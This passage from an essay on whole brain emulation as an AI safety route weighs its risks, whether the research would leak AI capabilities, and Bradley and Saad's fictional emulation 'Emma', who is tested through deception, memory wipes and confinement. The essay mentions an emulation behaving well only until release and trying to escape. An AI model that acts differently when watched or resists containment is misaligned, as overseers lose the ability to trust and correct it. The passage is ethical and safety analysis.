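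1 − (0.95 × (1 − x)) < 0.20

which means bringing x below about 15.8%. Emulated researchers might manage that, but if they made no difference, going through both transitions would raise the total risk to 24%.

### Could the research do more harm than good?

A separate argument is that brain-emulation research is harmful on balance, even if a finished emulation would be very beneficial. Before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they will learn how to model single neurons, small circuits and some of the rules of learning. Other developers could use those discoveries to build more capable AI long before anyone had reproduced the parts that make a person decent. If the project stalled before finishing an emulation, it would have contributed to more capable AI without producing a trustworthy emulated person.

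Filling the gaps with machine learning could make this worse. Training finds a method that works, but it may not be the one the brain uses. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become steadily less human as its artificial learning rules changed it.

Bostrom raises a similar concern about neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation but doesn't copy it closely enough to be an emulation. Eth compares the safety of three routes to human-level AI and reports that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of them.

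One reply is that AI has advanced quickly with little recent help from neuroscience. A rough estimate suggests that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Supporters of the argument answer that neuroscience hasn't uncovered enough yet. They have a point, since an estimate based on typical neuroscience can't be used to predict what knowledge would leak from a project close to success.

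Another reply is that mapping a brain is less risky than understanding it, because a wiring diagram reveals much less about how to build a learning machine than the rules by which synapses change do. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. But an emulated person who couldn't learn would be of little use, so any project that aimed at a working emulation would eventually need to know how synapses change.

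Researchers might try to keep that knowledge secret, but this would be difficult in a project that needed many specialists for many years. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards openness, though they think open methods would make emulation safer only if the computers running it can be kept secure, and more dangerous otherwise. The argument that research would do harm is therefore strongest for work on the brain's learning rules and fairly weak for mapping its connections.

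### Emma and the cost of making sure

Testing an emulated person thoroughly enough to trust her could mean treating her terribly. Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* with a fictional emulation called Emma. In their story, AI disasters in the 2030s lead governments to ban more advanced models of the usual kind. By 2080, a company called OpenMind is building emulations instead. It creates Emma by combining brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one person.

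Emma's mind is incoherent at first. Engineers adjust it for the equivalent of several million years before her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and for about another million before it becomes coherent. They then test whether she would harm humanity, erase her memory when she chooses badly, change her brain and test her again. This stage lasts about 10 million years of her experience, in just under two calendar years. They find that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so they keep returning her to that state.

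Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing that the process will harm her |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her |
| Suffering | Links unwanted thoughts to fear, and tests her with betrayal and bereavement |
| Deception | Makes her believe that she has escaped into the real world |
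| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs such as that humans shouldn't dominate AI |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts as well as her actions |
| Exploitation | Sells her work without paying her |
| Confinement | Keeps her in secure virtual environments and blocks her attempts to leave |
| Stunting | Limits her ability to improve herself or seek power |
| Disenfranchisement | Denies her a vote, property and the right to make contracts |

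Most of these wrongs have a safety purpose. If Emma knew when she was being tested, for example, she could behave well until her release. Bradley and Saad argue that developers would have to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, and should delay creating such beings until they can. They don't present the story as a forecast, or claim that nobody could align an emulation ethically.

OpenMind could say that it gives Emma enough pleasure to make her life worth living. Bradley and Saad reply that benefiting someone doesn't cancel out harming them, and that giving pleasure to a later copy doesn't compensate one already deleted. The company could also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise do it first. But if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared.

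Engineers might instead make Emma want to serve. Bradley and Saad point out that the engineers can't give her such wishes from the start, because the long process of shaping her values is itself part of the mistreatment. She also can't consent to that process in advance, since the process is what produces the person who agrees.

A copy of one particular volunteer would avoid part of this difficulty. The bookkeeper could read a description of the tests, including the staged ones, and agree to them before her scan. Her emulation would remember agreeing, and would start with a coherent mind and values of her own. But she would also remember that some of her experiences might be staged, so good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how she would act when the stakes were real. She might change her mind after the first bereavement, and the engineers would then have to stop or continue against her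 will.

If she failed a test, they could edit her until she passed, but each edit would make her less like the bookkeeper they had copied because they trusted her.
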